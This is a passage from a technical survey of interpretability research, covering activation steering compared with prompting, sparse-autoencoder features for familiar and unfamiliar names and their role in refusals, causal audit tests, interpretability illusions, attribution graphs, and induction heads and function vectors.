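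Rotation with uniform scaling gave "five" for the image with five people and zero for the two images without people. This suggests that the activation contained some information about the number of people even when the question was about arithmetic, but along directions that the later layers did not use for counting. These are only a few printed examples from one model, but they show that a map can correct answers without changing which images lie closest together.

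### Strengths that vary by token

Another way to study a prompt's effect is to build a steering method that imitates it. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), Heyman and Vandeputte measured how far a prompt moves the activation at each token of a reply. The usual steering formula adds the same vector at every token, but the prompt's effect was strong at some tokens and almost absent at others. For a prompt that asks for sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user), the effect was strongest at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could become more or less flattering.

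They therefore let the strength depend on the activation itself:

new activation = old activation + α × λ × direction

λ = max(0, old activation · w + b)

They trained the direction, the vector w and the number b so that the steered activations matched those under the prompt. In another version, they trained these only to match the text of the prompted reply. They also compared steering in one layer with steering in every layer.

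One test covered three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. A language model scored how strongly the replies showed each trait, from 0 to 100. To make the comparison fair, Heyman and Vandeputte set the strength of each method so that its replies were as coherent as the prompted ones. These are the results for the versions that they trained to match activations:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
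|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, constant strength | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| One layer, strength varies by token | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Every layer, constant strength | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Every layer, strength varies by token | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the steering strength helps a lot when only one layer is steered but makes little difference when every layer is. Steering every layer at a constant strength can therefore produce about as much of the trait as a prompt does, even though the prompt's effect is far from constant, so imitating the behaviour is weak evidence about how the prompt produces it.

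Matching the activations is a harder test. Heyman and Vandeputte divided the mismatch between the two changes by the size of the prompt's change, so that an error of 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no better than leaving the model alone. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, the method that steers every layer with varying strengths had a smaller error from layer 10 onwards than a reworded prompt for the same trait. Steering a single layer gave an error above 1 in that layer, but the error fell below 1 in later layers, apparently because they undid part of the unnatural change.

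The imitation failed for some instructions about format, such as "Include two sections". Gemma 2 9B followed 85.7 per cent of the format instructions when they were in the prompt, but 71.9 per cent with the best version of the new method. For several types of instruction, training barely reduced the mismatch in activations, which suggests that those instructions do not act along a single direction. Single-layer steering came closer to the prompt's behaviour when it was trained only on the text (66.1 per cent) than when it had to copy the prompt's activations (47.5 per cent). Five of the twelve types also require a detail, such as the number of sections, that one fixed vector cannot supply. According to the summary for the *Steer Like the LLM* conference presentation, the method handles single instructions but cannot yet replace a full system prompt.

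### Steering only the first positions

Prefix Steering, which Zhu and Zhu introduced in October 2026, adds a vector at the final token of the prompt, or at that token and the next four, and leaves the rest of the reply unsteered. They tested it on four models with between 1.7 and 32 billion weights and on five tasks: refusing harmful requests, expressing positive sentiment, being polite, and giving the final answer to a mathematics problem in each of two formats. For each method, they chose the layer and strength that gave the most control while preserving at least 80 per cent of the model's general ability.

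Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control that comes from steering the whole reply, and usually did less damage to other abilities. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer in a box, but steering gave stronger control over refusals and plain, unboxed answers. In the format tasks, the model reasons through the problem first, in a reply of up to 4,096 tokens, yet steering at the very start can still affect the format of the last line.

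Part of the reason a short push can replace a long one lies in how attention works. Zhu and Zhu show that a push at one position has approximately the same effect on an attention head's output as weaker pushes at many positions if

strength at one position = strength at many × (attention weight on all the steered positions ÷ attention weight on that position)

If a head puts half its attention on the steered positions together and a fifth on the chosen one, a single push at the chosen position must be 2.5 times as strong to match. In a test comparing a push at one position with pushes at 128, the strength given by this ratio produced the closest match of those tried. The match holds only for the output of attention, and other parts of the model may respond differently.

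Zhu and Zhu leave open how the effect persists. Later positions can attend both to the altered activation and to the words the model wrote because of it. In one example, steering the last token of a harmful request led the model to begin with "Sorry" and continue with a refusal. Researchers could separate the two routes by restoring the original activation as soon as the model has written "Sorry". If the refusal continues, the word is enough to sustain it without the altered activation.

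A prompt also has both routes, and attention heads can attend to its tokens at every step. Prefix Steering shows that a brief change at the start can be enough for some behaviours. This does not show that a prompt has no effect later, and the constant push in every layer does not show that a prompt's influence is constant.

### Where the contest between steering and prompting stands

If a prompt worked by adding a difference-of-means vector in one layer, adding that vector by hand should work about as well. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two for 500 concepts in the 2-billion and 9-billion-weight versions of Gemma 2. A language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for relevance, fluency and the presence of the concept, and the overall score was the harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero. Prompting averaged 0.894, compared with 0.543 for the best method that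 steers along a single direction and 0.239 for difference of means. Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 strengths for each concept, so a badly chosen strength is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

Heyman and Vandeputte have since beaten prompting on this benchmark. Their best method scored 0.871 to prompting's 0.731 in the smaller model and 1.120 to 1.075 in the larger one, mainly because the concepts were expressed more strongly in the replies. But the smaller model's replies also became noticeably less relevant.

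That lead disappears when more kinds of side effects are measured. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including this one, on the same two models, and also measured knowledge, mathematics, safety, social bias and truthfulness. No activation steering method expressed the target concepts more strongly than prompting without causing more side effects overall.

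Results on other tasks are more favourable to steering. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, remove the components of a steering vector along which other concepts vary more than the target does. In Gemma 2 9B, a short instruction beat their method on AxBench (1.03 against 0.84), but their method beat the instruction on emotion (89.4 against 76.7) and personality (82.4 against 70.4).

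Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, add that the comparison can seem unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. Training has refined whatever process a prompt sets off, and a vector added in one layer may bypass much of that process. A steering method could also outperform prompting by doing something that no prompt does. These scores are therefore a better guide to controlling a model than to understanding how prompts work.

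### A map that names no components

Cheng and Kriegeskorte predicted the activation for new stories, put it into the model and changed the answer. This shows that the state at the last token can cause the change in behaviour, which is more than showing that two sets of activations differ. They did not test removal, which would mean keeping the emotion question in the prompt and inserting the activation from the topic question. The model might still name the emotion in that case, because later attention heads can take information from the emotion question.

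But the map relates activations from two separate runs and is not a step the model carries out in either one. When the model receives the emotion question, it does not first compute the topic-question activation and then shift, rotate or mix it. Instead, attention heads combine information from the question and the story, and the map does not identify these heads. In this respect it is a phenomenal model, like the formulas for n, m and h in the nerve equations. Research on function vectors, by contrast, starts from the outputs of particular attention heads.

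One could reply that the arrangement of the activations is the right level of explanation and that the heads are unnecessary detail. Levy and Ross defended models of neurons in a similar way. The best support comes from tests with reworded questions. Cheng and Kriegeskorte wrote three paraphrases of the emotion question, fitted maps to each, and used them to predict activations under the original wording. In Llama-3-8B, these maps did almost as well as maps fitted to the original wording, except in the earliest layers. If many wordings lead to the same rearrangement, perhaps through different heads, the rearrangement may explain what they have in common better than a list of heads for any one of them.

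However, the arrangement is not general enough to support this reply. In LLaVA-OneVision, the maps carried over between wordings mainly in the deeper layers. When Cheng and Kriegeskorte applied Llama's maps for the emotional stories to the passages in different writing styles, the share explained by the shift fell markedly in the deeper layers. Ross's case also rests on a proof that a family of neuron models reduces to one equation, but nobody has derived these maps from how attention heads process a question.

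If the arrangement means the distances between stories, a more basic difficulty is that those distances play no part in a run that contains only one story. Shifts and rotations also change answers without changing the relative distances, so the distances cannot explain those changes. A geometric explanation would have to include the directions that later layers respond to, as well as where the stories lie.

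With that addition, the geometry can explain why a model is accurate across many stories. If joyful and sad stories lie far apart along a direction the later layers use, one boundary is enough to separate them, whichever heads put them there. Researchers would still have to trace the heads to explain how the emotion question leads the model to place the stories on either side of that boundary.

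## A familiar or an unfamiliar name in the question

Chat models often decline to answer questions about unfamiliar people or things. Gemma 2, a family of models from Google, answers questions about well-known basketball players but declines when asked about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. Since only the name differs between the prompts, the effect must begin at the name's tokens. Unlike Cheng and Kriegeskorte, who identified no components in their maps, researchers studying unfamiliar names have proposed particular features inside the model as the cause, and others have tested whether the model uses them.

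### Features that respond to names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had Gemma 2 complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as who directed "12 Angry Men". They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They left out the names in between.

They then searched the model's activations for features that separate the two groups, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

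activation ≈ constant + a₁ × direction 1 + a₂ × direction 2 + …

The network's encoder computes the strengths a₁, a₂ and so on from the activation, and sets any strength below a threshold to zero. Its decoder adds up the directions. Training rewards accurate sums and penalises non-zero strengths, so only a few features are active at any token. Researchers choose the concept before computing a difference of means, but with a sparse autoencoder they train the dictionary first and then look for what each feature responds to.

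For each feature, Ferrando and colleagues compared how often it was active at the last token of known and unknown names. They kept the features with the largest difference in their weakest category, so a feature that separated known from unknown names only for films would not qualify. The best features were in the middle layers. The top unknown-name feature responded to "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

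Adding the unknown-name feature's direction to the activations made Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model Ferrando and colleagues used, decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the direction of the top known-name feature slightly reduced refusals and led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Ferrando and colleagues had found both features in the base model, before chat training, so they suggest that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism.

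They also edited the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. This is better evidence than the steering result that refusals depend on the direction. But the edit covers every layer and every token, so it doesn't show that the feature's value at the name matters.

Ferrando and colleagues also traced a later step, in which certain attention heads copy facts from the last token of a name to the end of the prompt. These heads attend more to known names. Adding the unknown-name direction at the name reduced this attention, and adding the known-name direction increased it. An unfamiliar name may therefore keep the heads from retrieving facts. That would explain why the model lacks an answer, but not why it declines to give one, since it could guess instead.

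### Four claims about a feature

Che and Li audited the two features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They separate four claims that people often run together when they say that a model "uses" a feature:

- **Association:** the feature's values differ between known and unknown names, including names that played no part in finding it.
- **Control:** changing the feature by a stated amount changes how often the model declines.
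- **Sufficiency:** installing the value from an unknown name in a question about a known name makes the model decline as often as it does for the unknown name.
- **Use:** the model's tendency to decline depends on the feature's value, as removal or rescue can show.

The evidence for association held up on 800 names that Ferrando and colleagues had set aside for testing. When one known and one unknown name are picked at random, the known-name feature ranks them correctly about 87 per cent of the time and the unknown-name feature about 75 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

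The evidence for control also held up. On 400 questions about unknown names, the original form of steering raised the share the model declined from 33 to 79 per cent, an increase of 46.0 percentage points (95 per cent interval 40.5 to 51.5). A language model classified the replies, and it agreed well with human annotators on a separate set. The original scoring method, which searches for stock refusal phrases, would have put the steered share at 92 per cent.

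### Pushing a feature outside its natural range

The steering vector was about twice as long as the activation it was added to. Without steering, the unknown-name feature had a median value of 4.8 on a second set of 400 unknown names and never exceeded 31.7. Steering raised the feature's value to about 118.

Che and Li therefore ran the model on the second set with the feature fixed at each of two values, one near the top of its natural range and the other the value that steering reaches. They changed the feature only at the last token of the name.

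| Feature value | Questions declined | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited (median 4.8) | 37.0% | |
| 15.5, within the natural range | 38.5% | +1.5 (−1.2 to 4.2) |
| 117.8, far outside it | 49.0% | +12.0 |

The high value produced 10.5 points more refusals than the natural one (6.4 to 14.6). Che and Li suggest that so large a change can trigger later computations that natural variation in the feature never does, but the figures would also fit an effect proportional to the size of the change. The natural value moved the feature by about 11 units and the high value by about 112. In that case, the natural value would add 12.0 × 11 ÷ 112 ≈ 1.2 points, close to the 1.5 they measured. The feature may have the same weak effect per unit throughout, noticeable only when the change is large. Under either explanation, its natural variation explains little of why the model declines.

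The same table suggests a second reason the original steering had such a strong effect. Setting the feature to 117.8 at one token produced only about a quarter of the 46-point increase. The original method steered every token from the name to the end of the prompt, so most of its effect probably came from tokens after the name. The two experiments used different samples of questions from the same pool.

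Another test changes the name without changing what it refers to. The questions "What genre is *Battlefield Play4Free*?" and "What genre is BFP4F?" have the same answer. Across 500 such pairs, using the common name raised the model's accuracy by 11.2 points (7.6 to 14.8). It also raised the value of the known-name feature, so the common name could improve accuracy through that feature.

Che and Li kept the rare name in the question and copied in values from the run with the common name. Copying one layer's whole activation at the last token of the name raised accuracy by 10.6 points (7.2 to 14.0). Copying only the known-name feature changed it by −0.2 points (−2.0 to 1.6). Nearly all of the common name's advantage therefore passes through this activation, but not through the feature that best detects familiar names.

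Che and Li also tried the test on a direction for refusing instructions, to check that it could detect an effect at natural values. They moved the activation's projection on this direction to its average value for prompts that tell the model to refuse. Refusals rose by 29 points (18 to 39) on 100 new prompts.

### Exchanging values between known and unknown names

For the main test, Che and Li paired 148 questions about known names with similar questions about unknown ones. Before any intervention, Gemma declined to answer 30 per cent of the questions about known names and 58 per cent of those about unknown names, a difference of 27.7 points (20.3 to 35.1). Che and Li then swapped the feature values between the two questions in each pair.

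They also tested dense directions (differences in means between known and unknown names) in Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. A dense direction might capture more of what the model represents about familiarity than a single sparse feature does. In Llama, the natural contrast across 400 pairs was 44.8 points (40.0 to 49.5). In the scores below, 1 stands for the full effect.

| What they exchanged | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
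|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name feature, Gemma | 0.12 (−0.10 to 0.34) | 0.07 (−0.12 to 0.29) | Not run |
| Known-name feature, Gemma | 0.05 (−0.15 to 0.24) | 0.20 (0.00 to 0.39) | Not run |
| Dense direction, Gemma | 0.27 (0.12 to 0.42) | 0.61 (0.46 to 0.77) | 0.09 (0.00 to 0.23) |
| Dense direction, Llama | 0.89 (0.84 to 0.95) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |

The individual features account for little of the contrast. On average, the unknown-name feature differs by only 4.6 units between the two kinds of name, whereas steering raises it by about 113, roughly 25 times as much. But the intervals are wide, and the data from 148 pairs are consistent with the unknown-name feature accounting for anything from none of the contrast to a third of it. This is enough to reject the feature as the main explanation, but not to show that it plays no part.

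In Llama, installing the dense direction raised refusals for known names from 30 to 70 per cent, close to the 75 per cent for unknown names. But removing it from questions about unknown names lowered refusals only from 75 to 72 per cent. A researcher who ran only one of these tests would conclude either that the direction is the cause of the refusals or that it hardly matters, depending on the test.

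Gemma shows the reverse pattern, with stronger removal than installation and almost no rescue. It therefore resembles the earlier toy model in which both copies of a signal are necessary, while Llama resembles the one in which either copy is enough. But Llama's rescue score of 0.26 is lower than the either-copy model predicts if the earlier edit disrupts both copies. Che and Li suggest that later components may compensate for an edit, which would make the removal and rescue scores understate the direction's contribution.

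The scope of an edit also matters. Refusals fell by 6 points (2 to 11) when they removed the instruction-refusal direction at one layer and one token, and by 45 points (35 to 55) when they removed it at every layer and token. This may reconcile the audit with the weight edit by Ferrando and colleagues, which also covered the whole model. Gemma could depend on the unknown-name direction in many places without depending much on its value at the name.

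### Features that pass, and how to write a value back

One set of features did well on all three tests. Pythia-70M, a very small language model, prefers "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". Samuel Marks and colleagues had identified features that contribute to this choice, and Che and Li treated 147 of them as one set. They measured behaviour as the logit of the singular verb minus the logit of the plural verb. On average, this measure differed by 7.32 between singular and plural nouns.

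The published test sentences reused the nouns from which Marks and colleagues had identified the features, so Che and Li wrote new ones, which gave 232 pairs. They also tried two ways of writing the features' values into the model:

| Method | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the decoder directions | 0.95 (0.92 to 0.97) | 0.95 (0.91 to 0.98) | 0.88 (0.81 to 0.93) |
| Match the encoder's readings | 0.80 (0.77 to 0.83) | 0.98 (0.94 to 1.02) | 0.56 (0.47 to 0.65) |

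The two methods differ because a sparse autoencoder reads and writes a feature along different directions. Adding one unit of the unknown-name feature's decoder direction raises the encoder's reading of that feature by only 0.28. When Che and Li exchanged single features, they corrected for this by adding about 3.5 units for every unit of change they wanted in the reading, so the weak results for those features did not come from edits that fell short of their targets.

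With 147 features, adding one feature's decoder direction also changes the readings of the others. The first method adds every decoder direction in proportion to the requested change, which leaves the readings somewhat off. The second searches for a change to the activation that makes all the readings almost exactly right, but it reproduces the behaviour less well than the first.

This happens because the encoder is not part of the language model. Later layers receive the residual stream, and the two methods change it differently even when used to target the same feature values. In Woodward's terms, at least one of them changes something besides the variable it is meant to set, so "setting the feature to its natural value" does not fully describe an experiment.

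Measuring only how often the model preferred the right verb would have hidden the problem, because it did so in about 99 per cent of pairs under both methods. The strength of the preference differed from its natural value by an average of 0.6 logits with the first method and 1.5 with the second.

This success is less comparable to the result for the name features than it appears from the scores. Pythia-70M has only six layers, and the set includes features after each one. The logits are calculated directly from the features after the last layer, so writing those features comes close to writing the answer. Random sets of the same size and similar activity moved the logit difference by at most 0.65, so the choice of features matters. But the test does not show which of the 147 features are necessary, or how the early ones affect the later ones.

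### Edits that open a dormant pathway

Even an edit that uses natural values can produce the right behaviour by a route that the unedited model never takes. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. Their example, a tiny network that copies its input x to its output, is much like the earlier toy model with three numbers:

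hidden numbers = (x, 0, x)

output = 2 × second + third

The first hidden number has no effect on the output, the second is always 0, and the third carries the signal.

Suppose researchers take the direction halfway between the first two numbers, (0.71, 0.71, 0), and copy the projection onto it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output rises from 1 to 5, as if the input had been 5.

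Makelov and colleagues then found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, a language model that completes "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary". They trained a search procedure to find a direction that represents which name comes first. Copying its value from a sentence with the names in the other order should make the model prefer "John". They searched both the hidden numbers of the feed-forward block in layer 8, which earlier research had found unimportant for this task, and the residual stream after that layer.

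Each score below is the fall in the model's preference for "Mary" as a percentage of the original preference. A score above 100 per cent means that the average preference has reversed.

| What they copied | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

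The disconnected part of the feed-forward direction is the part that the block's output matrix maps to zero. The matrix turns 3,072 hidden numbers into 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues used the part that has no effect on the three attention heads that copy the name.

In the feed-forward block, removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect, and copying everything does not help. The search found effective directions even after the block's weights were replaced with random numbers, so such directions cannot show what the block learned in training.

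Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They point out that the third hidden number in the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal, fails the test of dropping the disconnected part. Its direction is (0, 0, 1). The part that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the remainder, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no net effect on the output. Copying along the first part alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

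This calculation depends on leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its original length. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues rescale such a part to length one. Rescaling removes the loss, although Wu and colleagues write that it would make the loss even larger. After rescaling, the edit copies exactly the combination of hidden numbers that determines the output, so the output is 5. The same is true of the halfway direction, because a network with one output has only one direction that matters. The test therefore cannot distinguish the good direction from the illusory one in this example, so Wu and colleagues still have a fair point, but for a different reason from the one they give.

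Wu and colleagues criticise the measure used for the GPT-2 result. The feed-forward edit changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They obtained about the same figure themselves, and 70 per cent for the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so three components with a similar effect could together change the answer. The two groups largely agree about what happens in GPT-2, including that the residual stream carries the information and the feed-forward block contributes little.

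Makelov and colleagues also concede that their argument depends on treating the boundaries between components as real. Rotating the axes of the small network makes the halfway direction the one that carries the signal, and the original third number then looks suspect. They answer that attention heads and feed-forward blocks have different functions in real models, so mixing them would make explanations worse.

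The illusion is less likely to affect Che and Li's edits because they are made to the residual stream, which already contains everything that earlier layers contribute at a token, so none of it can bypass the edit at that position. Makelov and colleagues also looked for a direction in GPT-2's residual stream that affects no later component, and found none. But a direction can still be irrelevant to one behaviour, so some risk remains.

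Copying the whole activation helps check for the illusion. In the feed-forward block, copying one direction had an effect but copying the whole activation did not. The experiment with common and rare names showed the opposite pattern, with an effect from the whole activation and none from the single feature. The illusion also doesn't readily explain the dense direction in Llama, because in the small network it would produce high scores for both removal and installation.

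### A default that recognition suppresses

Exchanging values can show that a feature matters, but not what it acts on. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs to propose a fuller account of how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku handles unfamiliar names. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail.

They first train a substitute for the model's feed-forward blocks. Like a sparse autoencoder, it is made of features, only a few of which are active at a time, but it learns to reproduce the blocks' outputs from their inputs instead of reconstructing activations. Each feature takes its input from one layer and can add to the substitute's output for that layer's block and every later one.

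For a given prompt, they keep the attention weights fixed at the values they had in the original model, and add error terms to make up for whatever the substitute gets wrong. The input to each feature is then a simple sum, in which every earlier feature contributes

contribution = activity of the earlier feature × weight of the connection

The graph shows these contributions as arrows from the prompt to the output. Removing the weaker ones typically leaves a tenth of the features and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent.

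In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known names and for questions with known answers suppress a group of "can't answer" features. On this account, the model declines by default and answers only if the "can't answer" features are suppressed. Suppose the input to one of these features is 3 − 4 × recognition, and the feature is active only when this is positive. If recognition is 1, the input is −1, so the feature is inactive and the model answers. If recognition is 0, the input is 3, so the feature is active and the model declines.

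A graph for a single prompt would not show this, because graphs normally include only active features. When the question is about Michael Jordan, the explanation has to cover why the "can't answer" features are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about "Michael Batkin" and looking at features active in at least one prompt of each pair. The answer came from contrasting two cases, as Lipton's view of explanation would suggest.

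This account differs from the most natural reading of the steering results in Gemma, which is that an unfamiliar name activates a feature that promotes refusal. Both accounts predict that the model answers questions about Jordan and declines questions about Batkin. They differ in what they predict for a name that activates neither kind of feature. If refusal is the default, the model should decline to discuss that name.

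In the audit, Che and Li set the known-name feature for unknown names to the value it has for known names, and refusals fell by 5.4 points (0.0 to 10.8). This was the largest of the four single-feature effects, and it was in the direction expected from suppression. But the interval reaches zero, and Gemma may not work like Claude.

Unlike a shift along a direction, the graph provides much of what mechanists ask for. It identifies parts, shows which act on which and in what order, and marks each influence as promoting or suppressing. Researchers can then test individual arrows in the original model. In an example from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and those that promote "Austin", but left the features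 for naming a capital largely unaffected. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features made the model answer "Sacramento".

These tests usually fall short of Che and Li's standard for use. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, but these features are never negative without intervention. The test therefore shows that the features can control the output in the predicted way, but not how much of the natural effect passes through them.

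The graph also describes the substitute, not the original model. Without error terms, the best substitute for an 18-layer model chose the same next word as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. With error terms, the outputs match exactly, but the two models can still compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by making the same edits in both. The effects were fairly similar one layer later (a cosine of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The error terms also leave a gap in the explanation, because they influence features and nothing in the graph explains where they come from.

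For unfamiliar names, the most serious omission is attention. The method fixes the attention weights, so a graph shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. For example, if "Aunt Sally" appears earlier in a text, the model completes a later "Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this completion, but not that the head attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" preceded it. Ferrando and colleagues found that fact-copying heads in Gemma attend more to familiar names. If Claude's heads do the same, the graphs for Jordan and Batkin start from different attention weights and do not explain why those weights differ.

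Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that they chose to present the successes, so an independent test of the account would be valuable. Che and Li cite two other studies of name features from 2026. Galeone and colleagues found that detecting invented names and steering refusal can involve different directions. Vicentino found that steering single features in a Qwen model did not bring its confidence closer to its accuracy, and that disabling several features at once led it to invent more answers. This could be because those features make the model decline, or because disabling them damaged the model more generally.

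A direct test would be to set the known-name features in the question about Michael Batkin to the values they have for Michael Jordan, changing nothing else. If the account is right, the "can't answer" features should turn off and Claude should invent an answer about Batkin. Restoring the "can't answer" features to their earlier values, while keeping the known-name features at their Jordan values, should then make Claude decline again.

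## A few worked examples in the prompt

Given the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a language model will usually write "slow", although the prompt never mentions opposites. It seldom does so when given only "fast:". Researchers call this in-context learning, because the model works out the task from the prompt while its weights stay fixed. Ferrando and colleagues began with features that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but researchers who study worked examples have mostly begun with attention heads that change the answer. They have now identified some of the heads that help produce the effect.

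A good comparison for the prompt is "hot: small, big: cold, fast:", the same list with its answers shuffled. The words and punctuation are the same, so if "slow" is less likely after the shuffled list, the reason must be how the words are paired.

### Copying what came next last time

The first proposed mechanism was the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues had found in models with two layers. Suppose a text consists of the tokens "lamp river stone lamp". An induction head makes "river" more likely to come next, with the help of a head in an earlier layer:

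1. At every position, the earlier head attends to the token just before and copies information about it. The activation at "river" now carries the information that "lamp" came before it.
2. At the second "lamp", the induction head forms a query that matches any position preceded by "lamp". The key at "river" fits, so the head attends to that position, copies information about "river" to the end of the text and raises the logit of "river".

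If the score for "river" is 5 and the scores for the other three positions are 0, the attention weight on "river" is e⁵ ÷ (e⁵ + 3), or about 0.98. Without the first step, the key at "river" would contain no information about "lamp", and the induction head could not find that position. "Attend" and "copy" here refer to operations in the attention equations.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Early in training, this advantage jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, at which point the model gives the later token roughly 1.5 times the probability of the earlier one. Induction heads formed in the same short period. One-layer models never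 formed them, and their in-context learning hardly improved.

The models' predictions on the opening of the first Harry Potter novel changed as one would expect. They became better at completing "Dursleys", a name the passage repeats, and worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had always followed "Mrs" earlier in the passage.

Two abilities that appear together may have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggested one themselves: the model might just then be learning to combine its layers, which would help many mechanisms at once. They therefore changed the architecture so that each head could mix in the previous token's key:

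new key = s × key at this position + (1 − s) × key at the previous position

The model learns the value of s, which lies between 0 and 1. The change replaces the earlier head, so an induction head needs only one layer. One-layer models with the change acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it sooner than they did without the change. Disabling the induction heads in small models without feed-forward blocks removed almost all of their in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues did not run such experiments on large models, and they described their evidence for those models as mainly correlational.

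Literal copying cannot produce "slow", however, because the word appears nowhere in the prompt. The prompt ends in a colon, so an induction head would promote "cold" and "small", the words that followed the earlier colons. Olsson and colleagues suggested that the same heads also complete looser patterns, in which the earlier tokens only resemble the current ones. Even if they do, some other part of the model has to supply "slow".

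### Replacing the examples with a vector

In 2023, two groups found that a single vector could provide much of the accuracy gained from examples in a prompt. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and recorded the activation at the last arrow in a middle layer. They then wrote it over the activation at the arrow in a prompt without examples, such as "Corn →". Because the first prompt ended in a different word, the vector could not contain the answer for "Corn". Across 18 tasks, models with this task vector kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy they had with examples. With neither examples nor vector, they reached only 10 to 20 per cent.

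Hendel and colleagues also ran a version in which the examples stayed in the prompt. When the examples showed verbs changing to the past tense, the model got 96 per cent of new verbs right. When the researchers kept those examples but inserted the vector for adding "-ing", the model gave the "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, its answers matched the inserted task 77 and 78 per cent of the time. Later attention heads could still have taken the original task from the examples, but the model usually performed the inserted task.

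A task vector is the whole activation at one position, so it does not show which components produced it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads responsible. They averaged each head's output at the last token over many correct prompts for a task. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. For example, if the replacement raised the probability of "slow" from 0.10 to 0.16, the head would score 0.06 on that prompt.

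After averaging the scores over prompts and tasks, they kept the highest-scoring heads. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, they kept 10 of 448. These heads attended mainly to the answers in the examples, such as "cold" and "small". The function vector for a task is the sum of their average outputs:

function vector = average output of head 1 + average output of head 2 + … + average output of head 10

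Todd and colleagues added this vector to the activation at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and French translation.

| Model | Heads kept | No examples | With vector | Shuffled examples | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 10 | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 50 | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
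| Llama 2 70B | 100 | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

They counted only questions that the model answered correctly after ten good examples, so the accuracy with examples is 100 per cent by construction. Che and Li's installation score for GPT-J is then (57.5 − 5.5) ÷ (100 − 5.5), or 0.55, and for Llama 2 it is 0.82. The vector does better with shuffled examples, probably because those examples already show the answer format.

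The antonym vector also works in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", it gave the opposite of the word within five tokens in 0.3 per cent of cases without the vector and 67.7 per cent with it.

### Which heads matter most

Induction heads and function vector heads had become rival explanations of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They scored every head on both roles and took the top 2 per cent for each. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by only 5 to 15 per cent in the others. But in most models, the function vector heads still had higher induction scores than about 90 per cent of all heads.

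This correlation can make removal experiments misleading, because disabling the strongest induction heads also disables some heads that contribute to the function vector. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment while leaving the top function vector heads intact. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads then reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples by about as much as disabling random heads. Disabling function vector heads while leaving the top induction heads intact still reduced accuracy substantially.

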